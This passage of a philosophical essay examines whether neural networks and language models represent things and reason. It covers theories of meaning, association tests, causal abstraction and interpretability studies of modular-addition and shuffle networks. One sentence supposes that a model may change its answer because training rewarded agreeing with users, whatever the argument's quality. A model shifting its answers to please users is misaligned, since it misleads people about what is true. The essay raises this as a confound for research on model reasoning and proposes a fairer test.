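Many philosophers have tried to explain the more robust relation in terms of the information a state carries. On the simplest version, a state means whatever reliably goes with it, as smoke means fire. But suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox at dusk. On the simple version, the state means "dog, or fox at dusk", so it is never wrong. Dretske, whom Egan quotes, considers this a defect because only a system that can get things wrong has something close to meaning when it gets them right.

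Williams and colleagues describe work that also requires the system to use the information. Researchers had found a direction in a language model's activations that tracked whether statements were true, and had called it the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the model might not use this information. Later experimenters changed such directions to see whether the model's answers changed too. These tests rule out states that carry information the model doesn't use, but they still depend on the researcher having described the information correctly.

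Another theory holds that a state means what it was selected for. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive, and training likewise keeps the changes to a network that reduce its errors. This gives a standard of error that doesn't depend on the users. If the trained network answered "8" to 100 and 20, it would have failed at what training shaped it to do. But the training program only compared one label with another, so it selected for the right label, regardless of whether the label meant a number or a note. The theory also makes meaning depend on history, which Cummins thinks conflicts with the idea that thinking depends only on a system's formal structure. Wittgenstein's accidental machine illustrates the conflict. It has no history of selection, so on this theory its states would mean nothing, however well it worked.

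More experiments on the network wouldn't settle whether its states stand for numbers or notes. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state, from its content, what the state stands for. Swapping and removing activations shows how the vehicles affect one another. We would expect the same result from every swap whether a direction represents a number or a note.

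A large language model's states allow far fewer such alternatives. Its states for "rain" affect its states for clouds, umbrellas, wet streets and canceled picnics, and in a model that accepts images they also respond to pictures of rain. Few other subjects would fit the same pattern, so structure, information and training history all support roughly the same interpretation. The model may be connected to actual rain mostly through what people have written about it, but Helen Keller also learned much of what she knew through other people's words. This would not persuade Searle, since he could carry out all of these computations by hand too. But for anyone who thinks that some such connection can give a state its meaning, the case is far stronger for a language model than for the adding network.

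### Reading propositions from a network

Reasoning leads from one proposition to another, and a proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Most research on networks looks instead for features, which may stand only for an object or a property, such as Paris. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers look for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that the house is on fire or intending that it be on fire. They would log the propositions that describe a system's goals and its picture of the world. This log could show whether a network holds the premises and the conclusion of an argument, but Chalmers says that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for producing one. The proposal also presupposes a theory of what makes a state mean one proposition and not another.

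Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, present their method as a first step. It scores how strongly a neuron (a single unit) speaks for a proposition. Researchers first choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of all the 3s. The method records the neuron's activation in each situation and treats it as evidence. It multiplies the probability of each situation by e raised to the power of the activation, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The score for a proposition A is

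strength = ½ log(odds of A afterwards / odds of A before).

Suppose there are four images, all equally likely, and two of them are 3s. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The weights become 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to 10.11/2, or about 5.05. The strength is half the natural logarithm of 5.05, about 0.81. A negative value means the neuron is evidence against the proposition.

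Hornischer and Leitgeb tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. Scores were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones, and each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit. For images of a given digit, they also took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Making the network output a particular digit that wasn't in the image was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits and less often for 3, 4 and 9.

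These interventions are evidence that the scores describe something the network uses, but they don't show that the network has reasons in the ordinary sense. The method would also give a barometer a score for "it will rain", though a barometer has no reasons for anything. Using the word "reason" here could easily be like naming a program "UNDERSTAND", which doesn't make the program understand anything.

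The method also relies on the researchers to choose the situations and the propositions of interest. With 1,024 situations, a neuron gets a score for each of 2¹⁰²⁴ − 2 propositions, nearly all of which are arbitrary collections of images. And the method can't determine whether the network that adds modulo 113 is dealing with numbers or musical notes. "The sum is 7" and "the tune ends on note 7" are true in exactly the same situations, so the method treats them as one proposition.

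## The views that networks associate, or reason only to a degree

Even if a language model has states that stand for things in the world, the steps between those states might not be reasoning. They could be associations, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind, or something between association and reasoning.

### Thinking badly and not thinking

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from two premises that ChatGPT does not think at all:

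1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Gottlieb and colleagues set out the details in order to reply. In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They say we should decide that it isn't a thinker, not that it is a spectacularly irrational one. In support of the second premise, they think ChatGPT's beliefs would be about patterns in English text, and that going from facts about the word "Paris" to a conclusion about Paris confuses a word with the thing it names.

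The second premise is doubtful. Text about Paris is often good evidence about Paris, and a model's states are unlikely to be only about words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

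Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise instead. They argue that an irrational model thinks, because being irrational means making bad inferences, and even a bad inference is a kind of thinking. They compare this to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is a mistake but is still seeing.

This is right about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang imagine a thinker that gets nothing right. Haugeland's point about interpretation applies to that case, since we would have no grounds for saying that such a system had any particular beliefs. Language models are far from that extreme, so their failures don't show that they aren't thinkers.

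A model might also be neither rational nor irrational. A rock is neither because it doesn't think. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a mind that thinks only by association could also be neither. They suspect that language models, if they think at all, have minds of this kind.

### A test for association

Eric Mandelbaum holds that only extinction and counterconditioning can change an association. In extinction, the two associated things stop occurring together. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell will eventually stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. In counterconditioning, one of the two things acquires the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. In an example that Gottlieb and colleagues take from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and throws up. The smell then makes her feel sick, even after she learns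 that the cause was poison on the fish and not the lutefisk itself.

By their test, therefore, a step between two mental states is probably associative if people can directly change it only by extinction or counterconditioning, and never by giving reasons. They include "directly" because brain surgery could disrupt a step of any kind.

Gottlieb and colleagues then consider four ways to change a trained language model. One is to continue its original training on new text. For example, a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always continue "sleep" with "furiously". After enough training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will continue "sleep" with "peacefully" instead. The researchers call this extinction.

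Another example is fine-tuning with human ratings. A model trained on internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question". Raters give such replies low scores, training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score, and the model stops giving those replies. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as counterconditioning, whether or not the model feels anything, because the scores discourage or encourage behavior.

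Users can also change settings such as temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures its answers vary. Gottlieb and colleagues don't count this as a direct change. They compare it to wiring someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she does math, which would reveal nothing about how she did math before.

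Conversation is the remaining case, and the whole argument depends on it. If giving a model reasons in a chat can change its steps, the test does not classify those steps as associative.

### Changing a model's answer by argument

Gottlieb and colleagues accept that a model can respond appropriately when people give it what look like reasons. A model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples. If told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it will answer that 4 goes with 9, as the formula y = 2x + 1 requires. They grant that this doesn't look much like learning by association.

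Gottlieb and colleagues base their reply on the fact that a model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas. This is a good reason to change the answer, but people can have a good reason to do something and still do it for a different one. Someone may eat vegetables only to please her parents, for example, even though they are healthy. For the correction to be rational, the model has to change its answer for the reason the user gave. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reason is a belief, a proposition or a fact, but Gottlieb and colleagues argue that on any of these views the model must at least believe what the user told it. They think that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, so it can't acquire a belief from a conversation that doesn't change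 them.

The weakest step is the claim about where beliefs have to be. A running model's activations can represent things that the weights could not have stored in advance. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers found that its activations represent which discs are on which squares at each point in the game. When they changed the activations representing a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model could keep track of a particular game it had not seen before with no change to its weights.

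The conversation is also a kind of memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the text a model writes before its final answer as this kind of memory. Each token comes from a separate run of the network, and the growing text carries the state of the process from one run to the next.

Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that these are passing states, not lasting beliefs, but their own definition of thoughts includes momentary judgements too. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change her mind, even if she forgets the whole conversation an hour later. Some accounts of belief also do not tie it to weights. Hase et al. (2024) measure how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities depend on the conversation so far, so on this account a model's beliefs could change while its weights do not.

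A more basic reason why fixed weights don't count against reasoning is that someone who reasons by modus ponens normally keeps the rule and changes the premises, as in the example of the roof over the streets. So we would expect a reasoner's general procedures to stay fixed during a conversation while the information they work on changes.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a chat could change a model rationally by redirecting its attention, without giving it new beliefs. They use Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when an employer who has inferred something from a prejudice looks only at certain parts of each CV. To apply this view to a model, we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences, so it shows at most that attention can't settle the question. They need the stronger claim that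 chatting is not a way of giving a model reasons that it acts on, which they haven't established.

A correction in a chat may not be rational. A model may change its answer because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, and a bad argument would then work as well as a good one. A fairer test would give a model good reasons, irrelevant remarks and plain insistence, and compare the effects. If only the good reasons changed its answer, and changed it in the right direction on unfamiliar subjects, the step would fail the test for association.

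### The test applied to a rule inside the network

Gottlieb and colleagues mostly set aside evidence from inside models. They mention findings that transformers do not use variable binding, which ties a particular value to a general slot such as the x in a formula, and they expect such research to help their case more than it hurts. But they define an association as a link with no formal rule or other mental process in between, and researchers investigate what lies in between when they swap and remove parts of a model.

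Nobody can give reasons to the network that adds modulo 113, because it accepts only pairs of numbers, but people could change its answers by training it on a different table. If its states count as mental at all, its steps are therefore probably associative by the test. Yet it correctly adds thousands of pairs that were not in its training data, using a procedure that researchers can write down. If 100 and 20 were one of those pairs, the network could not have learned the answer, 7, from repeated pairing.

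Gottlieb and colleagues say only "probably", so one exception does not refute them, but it does show that a step can be unresponsive to reasons and still follow a general rule. The way a network learned something also does not determine what it learned. Children learn long division by drill, with rewards for right answers, but they still learn a procedure.

A circuit called an induction head fits neither half of the test. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears once in a text and "Michael" comes up again later. Beckmann and Queloz explain that one attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". A later head finds the marked word and raises that word's score as the next word. The circuit works equally well on random strings of tokens. A single occurrence is enough to change what the model predicts, without repeated exposure or reward, but the earlier mention of a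 name is hardly a reason for the prediction.

Giving the network a new conditional, such as the one about the blue flag and the shop, is a better test than this one of whether it has a general procedure for drawing conclusions.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis that models retrieve approximately what they need also gives memory the main role, but it allows for much more than links between pairs of ideas. It mainly concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, he compared this text to the words people mumble to jog their memory, which matter little as long as they bring up something useful. The text fills the model's context with material that makes it more likely to produce the next piece of something that resembles reasoning. He finds it implausible that a model would describe the steps to a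 solution before finding it, because the way developers train these models makes describing the steps much harder than guessing the answer.

The hypothesis explains some odd findings, such as the one in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) that models trained on steps with no relation to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct steps. It also suggests why reasoning models have improved so steadily at coding and mathematics. Programs and proofs are either right or wrong, so training can reward a model for combining steps that pass the check, even if the model never learns a general method. Kambhampati thinks that most of the time models probably don't learn the algorithm behind the steps they imitate.

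Kambhampati expects a model to fail beyond a certain number of steps, a limit he calls the inference horizon. A 2025 paper by researchers at Apple reported that models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of some puzzles, and he thinks those models had reached this limit. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the result came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Kambhampati can accept that newer models get further, since they have learned from more examples, but his claim is hard to test if the limit can always move.

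The word "approximate" causes a similar difficulty, because a model that adapts a stored example to a new problem needs some way of adapting it, and that could be a general rule. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with small tables, models used general steps even to look up someone's job or city, so a model can retrieve something and follow a rule at the same time.

The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how similar a stored example must be. Without a limit, its defenders could describe any success, including the unit distance proof, as retrieval of something similar enough. An extracted rule can provide a clearer test. If researchers find a compact procedure that produces a model's answers on some task, and removing it destroys the model's performance on new cases, then the model is not merely stitching together examples on that task. The adding network passes this test,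 but Kambhampati was not referring to that kind of system.

### Inference as refined association

Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author, rejects the sharp division that Gottlieb and colleagues' test assumes. In a 2019 account, which they summarize, he treats inference as a "rarefied" form of association. He wants to explain how animals and infants could make rational inferences without language, which is difficult if inference requires explicit premises or formal rules.

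Buckner gives the example of a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. The sight of a giraffe is therefore an ambiguous cue that can mean danger or food, depending on where the giraffe is. A lioness compares the present scene with earlier ones, judges that it is the safe kind, and attacks. Buckner counts this judgement as an inference, although it rests on similarity rather than a formal rule.

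Such an inference can go wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has covered the ground with a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap a giraffe. The lioness can't see the difference, attacks, and gets kicked in the head.

On this account, a network doesn't need an extractable rule to infer. A network that compares each new case with what it has learned about earlier ones might qualify, even if no short rule described its judgements. Language models do something like this with ambiguous words. They treat "bank" differently when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, much as the lioness treats a giraffe differently in deep sand. The adding network is a worse candidate because, although its rule is exact and general, its inputs are never ambiguous and it has no experience of different situations to draw on.

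It can also be hard to tell a rule from a judgement of similarity. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater distinguish the two by how a system matches stored information with a new item. On a natural reading, a rule's condition either fits or doesn't, whereas similarity comes in degrees. The unit described earlier, which nearly follows the rule "at least two of the first three inputs", adds up evidence of different weights and fires when there is enough. We would expect its one miss if people had summarized a judgement of similarity as a rule. The adding network combines both kinds of matching, since it adds the angles by a fixed rule and then scores every possible answer by how close it is to the result.

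### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz also give a graded account, but they grade understanding, which they describe as grasping how things are connected. They distinguish it from abstract reasoning that works on any subject. Their scale has three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as they are in fact connected, for example by linking Marie Curie to physics. It can also keep up with changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
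- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized cases with a compact circuit that produces the right answer for all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is the network that adds modulo 113. Training penalized large weights, which gave a compact method an advantage over a memorized table. They say the network's circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. They regard the induction head as only a step toward such understanding, because it applies to any content but doesn't connect facts.

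An extracted rule can therefore place a network in the top tier, provided the network actually uses the rule. By contrast, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of bare inferential transitions implies that the adding network doesn't infer, because its states lack the right structure. The two conclusions are compatible, since a system might capture a principle without drawing inferences.

The pocket calculator is also a problem for this account, because its circuits are compact and cover far more sums than anyone could list. Beckmann and Queloz can say that the adding network discovered its method and the calculator didn't. But a new machine given a copy of the network's final weights would carry out the same steps without having discovered anything. If the copy understands modular addition as well as the original does, it is hard to deny the calculator some understanding of ordinary addition.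 If it doesn't, understanding depends on a history that makes no difference to how the system works now.

The tiers apply to mechanisms, and one model can have mechanisms of several kinds. Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler shortcuts take less computation as the board fills up. Finding a rule in a model therefore doesn't show that the model always uses it.

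Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from fluid understanding, which would let it work out a new principle while in use. The adding network has only the crystallized kind. A language model that works out y = 2x + 1 from three examples at least seems to do more. The formula it follows exists only in the model's activations during that conversation, so researchers who looked only at the weights would miss it.

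### Degrees of what?

In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo define an inference as a step between representations that can be more or less rational in the light of information relevant to the organism. This allows for inference in animals, in parts of the brain and perhaps in some machines. Critics say that the definition confuses inference with association. Laukaityte and Colombo reply that there is a continuum from mere causation to conscious reasoning in language. Researchers can still say that one step is nearer to an end of the continuum than another, which is a reply to the natural complaint that talk of degrees avoids the question.

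Paul Bello, commenting on their essay, doubts that deliberate reasoning fits on a spectrum. When people consciously work with premises, they have a kind of control that is missing when a conclusion just comes to mind. He suspects that this control depends on a system's powers, and that these powers differ abruptly between species. Another reader worries that if every step from input to output counts as an inference, the word will no longer distinguish inference from any other cause and effect.

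Borderline cases are not a good objection, since some people are plainly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Bello's objection is stronger because it raises the possibility that the scale measures several things at once. Baldness depends mostly on how much hair someone has, but a step in thought can vary in how general a rule it follows, how well it responds to new evidence, and how much the whole system controls it.

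A system can have some of these features without the others, so neither the adding network nor the lioness simply reasons to a greater degree than the other. The adding network's rule covers every case in its domain, but no evidence can change the network's answer to a sum without retraining. A few bad kicks would change the lioness's mind, and the whole animal acts on her judgement, but she has learned about only one kind of situation.

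## Whether the rule is in the network or only in the description

The formula "the remainder of a + b after division by 113" describes every answer the adding network should give, but it would equally describe the answers from a lookup table with 12,769 entries or a person working by hand.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine distinguished behavior that fits a rule from behavior that the rule guides. Behavior fits a rule whenever the rule accurately describes it. A rule guides behavior only if it is one of the behavior's causes. Quine's clear case of guidance is a person who knows the rule and can state it. Someone who learned English from a textbook may be guided by a rule about adding "-s" to verbs. A four-year-old's sentences mostly fit the same rule, though she has never heard the word "verb".

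Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky held that rules can guide speakers who can't state them. Quine pointed out that two different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences. A speaker's sentences then fit both sets, so anyone who says that one of them is in the speaker's head needs further evidence. For example, "double the number" and "add the number to itself" always give the same answer, so no list of answers could show which rule someone used.

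Researchers who extract rules from networks are in the linguists' position, except that they can look inside the head.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made the problem harder in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, "quus":

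x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

On this suggestion, 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5, so 125 is a mistake. All her earlier answers fit both rules. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she was following one rule and not the other.

Kripke argues that a machine's physical parts alone do not settle which rule it follows, for two reasons. First, a machine is finite. It will wear out long before it reaches most of the sums that addition covers, so what it does in its lifetime fits many rules. Second, a machine can break down. If a wire melts and an adding machine displays 5 for 68 + 57, we say that it has malfunctioned, but a machine built to compute quus would be working correctly if it gave the same answer. Kripke thinks that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer had in mind.

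Part of this problem doesn't arise for the adding network, because it has only 12,769 possible inputs and researchers can run them all. Like a designer's program, the file of weights also determines what a chip running the network ought to output, so if a memory fault changes a weight, the chip has malfunctioned. But nobody wrote the file to express a rule. If the weights themselves give a wrong answer for three pairs, the file is equally compatible with saying that the network adds but sometimes makes errors and with saying that it follows a rule with three exceptions. For a language model, Kripke's point about finite behavior also applies in full, since nobody will ever try more than a tiny fraction of the texts it could receive.

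### One cause behind many cases

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans proposed a way to answer Quine. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One theory gives the meaning of each sentence separately and needs 100 principles. Another needs only 21, one for each name and predicate and one for combining them. Both theories fit a speaker who understands all 100 sentences.

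Evans argued that the theories still differ about causes. If the speaker has the shorter theory, one internal state underlies her understanding of all ten sentences about John. An injury that destroyed this state would make her lose all ten together, and if she learned a new name from a couple of sentences, she would understand the other eight at once. If she has the longer theory, she could stop understanding "John is bald" and still understand the rest. Martin Davies later made the condition more exact, requiring that wherever the theory uses a single principle to derive several results, a single state of the speaker help explain all of them.

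This condition is a good reply to at least part of Kripke's puzzle. Imagine two networks that both compute quus. In the first, a single mechanism adds any two numbers, and a separate detector replaces the answer with 5 if either number is 57 or more. In the second, nothing adds 68 and 57. Deleting the detector makes the first network answer 125 for those numbers, but no deletion makes the second network do so. The first network therefore contains a rule for addition that the detector overrides, although its outputs never show this. The skeptic can still ask what makes 125 the answer the network should give. The network's causal structure doesn't settle that, and neither Evans nor Davies claimed that it does.

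Some networks may have no separable causes to find. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made this case in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that ordinary talk of beliefs treats them as functionally discrete, meaning that one belief can produce an action while another plays no part. Alice might have reason to go to her office both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, yet go only because of the email. They then trained a small network with four hidden units to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and trained another on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". The extra statement was not stored in any particular place, since weights differed throughout the two networks and every weight took part in every judgement. They concluded that it made no sense to ask which stored statement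 had caused a given answer, and that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them.

Their argument assumes that a separable cause must appear as particular units or weights. Later work has weakened that assumption, because several quantities can share the same units and still be separable when researchers describe the activations along different axes. In the adding network, the quantities that matter lie along ten directions spread over hundreds of hidden units, and removing those ten destroys performance on all pairs at once, which is the pattern of loss Evans described. Strictly, though, the network has five such causes, one for each frequency, and each contributes to every answer.

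### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard turn the idea of matching causes into a general theory of when a system carries out a computation. They treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a function that determines it from others. An intervention overrides one of these functions, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value.

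Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map T translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables, and each permitted intervention i on the network corresponds to an intervention i* on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted i,

T(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under i*.

Running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. This must hold when someone interferes with the network as well as when it runs normally, so it is a much stricter requirement than matching answers. One way to test it is to swap activations between runs.

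Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to say whether the pairs match, meaning that the things are the same within both pairs or different within both. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes and two different faces. The obvious algorithm compares the things in the first pair, compares those in the second, and then compares the two results.

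A network with the right weights can do this in a way that is easy to follow. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. Four hidden units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with any negative result replaced by 0. Let a be the sum of the first two units, which is 0 if the first pair of inputs matches and 1 if it doesn't, and let b be the corresponding sum for the second pair. The rest of the network computes |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), again replacing a negative result with 0. The output is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "yes".

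In the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, and the output is 0.01, or "no". If we replace the values of the third and fourth hidden units with those from a run in which the second pair matched, which are both 0, the output becomes 0 and the answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

In an earlier experiment that Geiger and colleagues describe, a network learned this task from examples, but no set of its hidden units corresponded to either comparison. Rotating the axes of the network's activation space was enough to reveal both. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow translating the network's variables before matching them to the algorithm's. They propose that a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of some translation of the system.

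The hard part is deciding how much translation to allow. Consider a circuit in which one component compares the first pair and another computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No component compares the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the two components agree, so someone can define a new variable, "the components agree", and call it the missing comparison. The circuit then satisfies the definition, although this translation requires odd interventions. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, whether or not it does, someone has to replace the component that produces the final answer with one that compares only the second pair.

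Geiger and colleagues grant that many people will feel that this circuit does not carry out the obvious algorithm. They are still inclined to say that it does, as long as the only aim is to explain and control one precisely defined behavior. By Evans and Davies's condition it does not, because no single state of the circuit underlies all the cases in which the second pair matches. That seems the better answer for deciding what is in the circuit, because the intervention here supplies the comparison that the circuit was supposed to contain.

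### When any network matches any algorithm

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older version of this worry about ordinary objects. They argued that if a system computes whenever its physical states can be mapped onto the states of a program, then almost everything computes almost everything. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar. Philosophers such as David Chalmers answered that the physical states must also cause one another in the way the program specifies, including in circumstances that don't actually arise.

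In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that this answer is not enough by itself. They proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for its task. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are that the network gives the right outputs, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and loses roughly no information from one layer to the next. Sutter's team went further by testing language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Untrained models can't do this, but with flexible enough translations the results of the swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

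For example, suppose someone claims that the adding network works in decimal columns, as children do at school. For 67 + 58, a child adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 125, then subtracts 113 to get 12. The network's early activations identify both numbers, so an elaborate translation can work out from them that a child would carry 1, and call the result "the carry". If the carry were 0, the sum would be 115 and the answer 2. So when the experimenter sets "the carry" to 0, the translation picks out activations that lead the network to answer 2. Every such test succeeds, even though the translation computes the carry rather than the network.

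Geiger and colleagues consider an optimistic reading of the theorem, in which it provides a method for controlling a network through concepts that people understand. Such control is much of what we want from a causal explanation. But Sutter's team found the translations hard to obtain in practice, and could not always extract them from networks with several layers. A method that contains the whole algorithm would also control a network that lacked the algorithm, so it can't be evidence that the network reasons by that algorithm.

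The usual remedy is to restrict the translations, most often to rotations and other linear maps. A linear map can pick out directions in the activations but can't do much calculating of its own, so a successful translation is better evidence about the network. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are a counterexample, because they store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the magnitude along that direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored nonlinearly. That is encouraging, though most researchers have looked only for linear ones.

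A less arbitrary restriction is to require that a translation help predict what happens in new cases. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should manage the task at once when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A translation fitted to faces alone gives no reason to expect this unless it has found something the child uses. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which internal variables, located with linear maps, helped to predict when language models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The decimal-column story about the adding network yields no such predictions, because someone would have to extend its translation by hand for each new case.

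### Several explanations of one network

Even with modest translations, more than one explanation may remain. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in 2025 on networks small enough that they could list every candidate. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true". The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could reproduce its behavior alone, and then for logical steps that those parts might be carrying out. They also started from algorithms and looked for matching places in the network. Many parts of one network reproduced its behavior perfectly, a single part had many logical interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests.

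Some of this variety is harmless. Suppose a component's output is high when both of its inputs are high, and low otherwise. The component computes "and" if high stands for "true", but "or" if high stands for "false", because its output is then "true" whenever at least one input is. The two descriptions include the same causes and effects and differ only in what the states stand for. This is still awkward for a theory on which reasoning means following a rule of logic, because which rule the component follows depends on something outside it.

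Other disagreements are about the causes themselves. The "clock" and "pizza" methods of modular addition give the same answers by different steps, as Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Both place each number on a circle. The clock method turns through one angle and then the other, which requires multiplying coordinates. The pizza method only averages the two points. Their midpoint is

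cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

which lies on the line through the center at half the angle of the sum. Doubling that angle gives the answer. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the points are at 140.2° and 172.0°, and their midpoint is at 156.1°. Twice that is 312.2°, the angle of the number 7.

The factor in front of the formula shows which method a network uses. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and gives little information about the angle. With k = 14, this happens to 100 and 96, whose midpoint is only 0.014 from the center, compared with 0.96 for 100 and 20. A pizza network therefore has to rely on its other frequencies for 100 + 96, while a clock network handles all pairs equally well. So the two explanations predict different scores, even where both predict the right answer. Zhong's team could shift networks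 from one method toward the other by changing how freely attention could vary during training.

Both kinds of network put numbers on circles and combine them to find the angle of the sum, so at a coarser level they do the same thing. Whether they follow one rule or two depends on how much detail a "rule" should include. That is a choice about description, and it doesn't change the facts about midpoints.

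### Two readings of shuffled cards

A dispute about a related task was harder to settle. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Researchers trained networks to take any two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Mathematicians call this multiplication in a group, and unlike in ordinary addition, the order matters.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in 2023 that such networks use a method related to the clock method. The network represents each shuffle by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined one. It then scores each possible answer by how well its matrix fits that product. Dashiell Stander and colleagues, working on very similar networks, found what they took to be a different algorithm. In their account, the hidden units sort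 shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to fourth place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves the card in third place to fourth, the combined shuffle belongs to that class. The network identifies the answer by combining enough facts like this.

Both teams had evidence from inside the networks, and unsurprisingly, it overlapped. Facts about which card goes where can be written as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, and these grids multiply as the matrix account requires. Patterns that support one reading can therefore easily seem to support the other.

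Wilson Wu and colleagues compared the accounts in 2024 by trying to turn each into a proof. A computer can establish a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, which requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove its accuracy with less computation, by showing from the weights that it must answer whole families of cases correctly. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to assume the worst case for the missing part, and the guaranteed accuracy falls, perhaps to a useless level.

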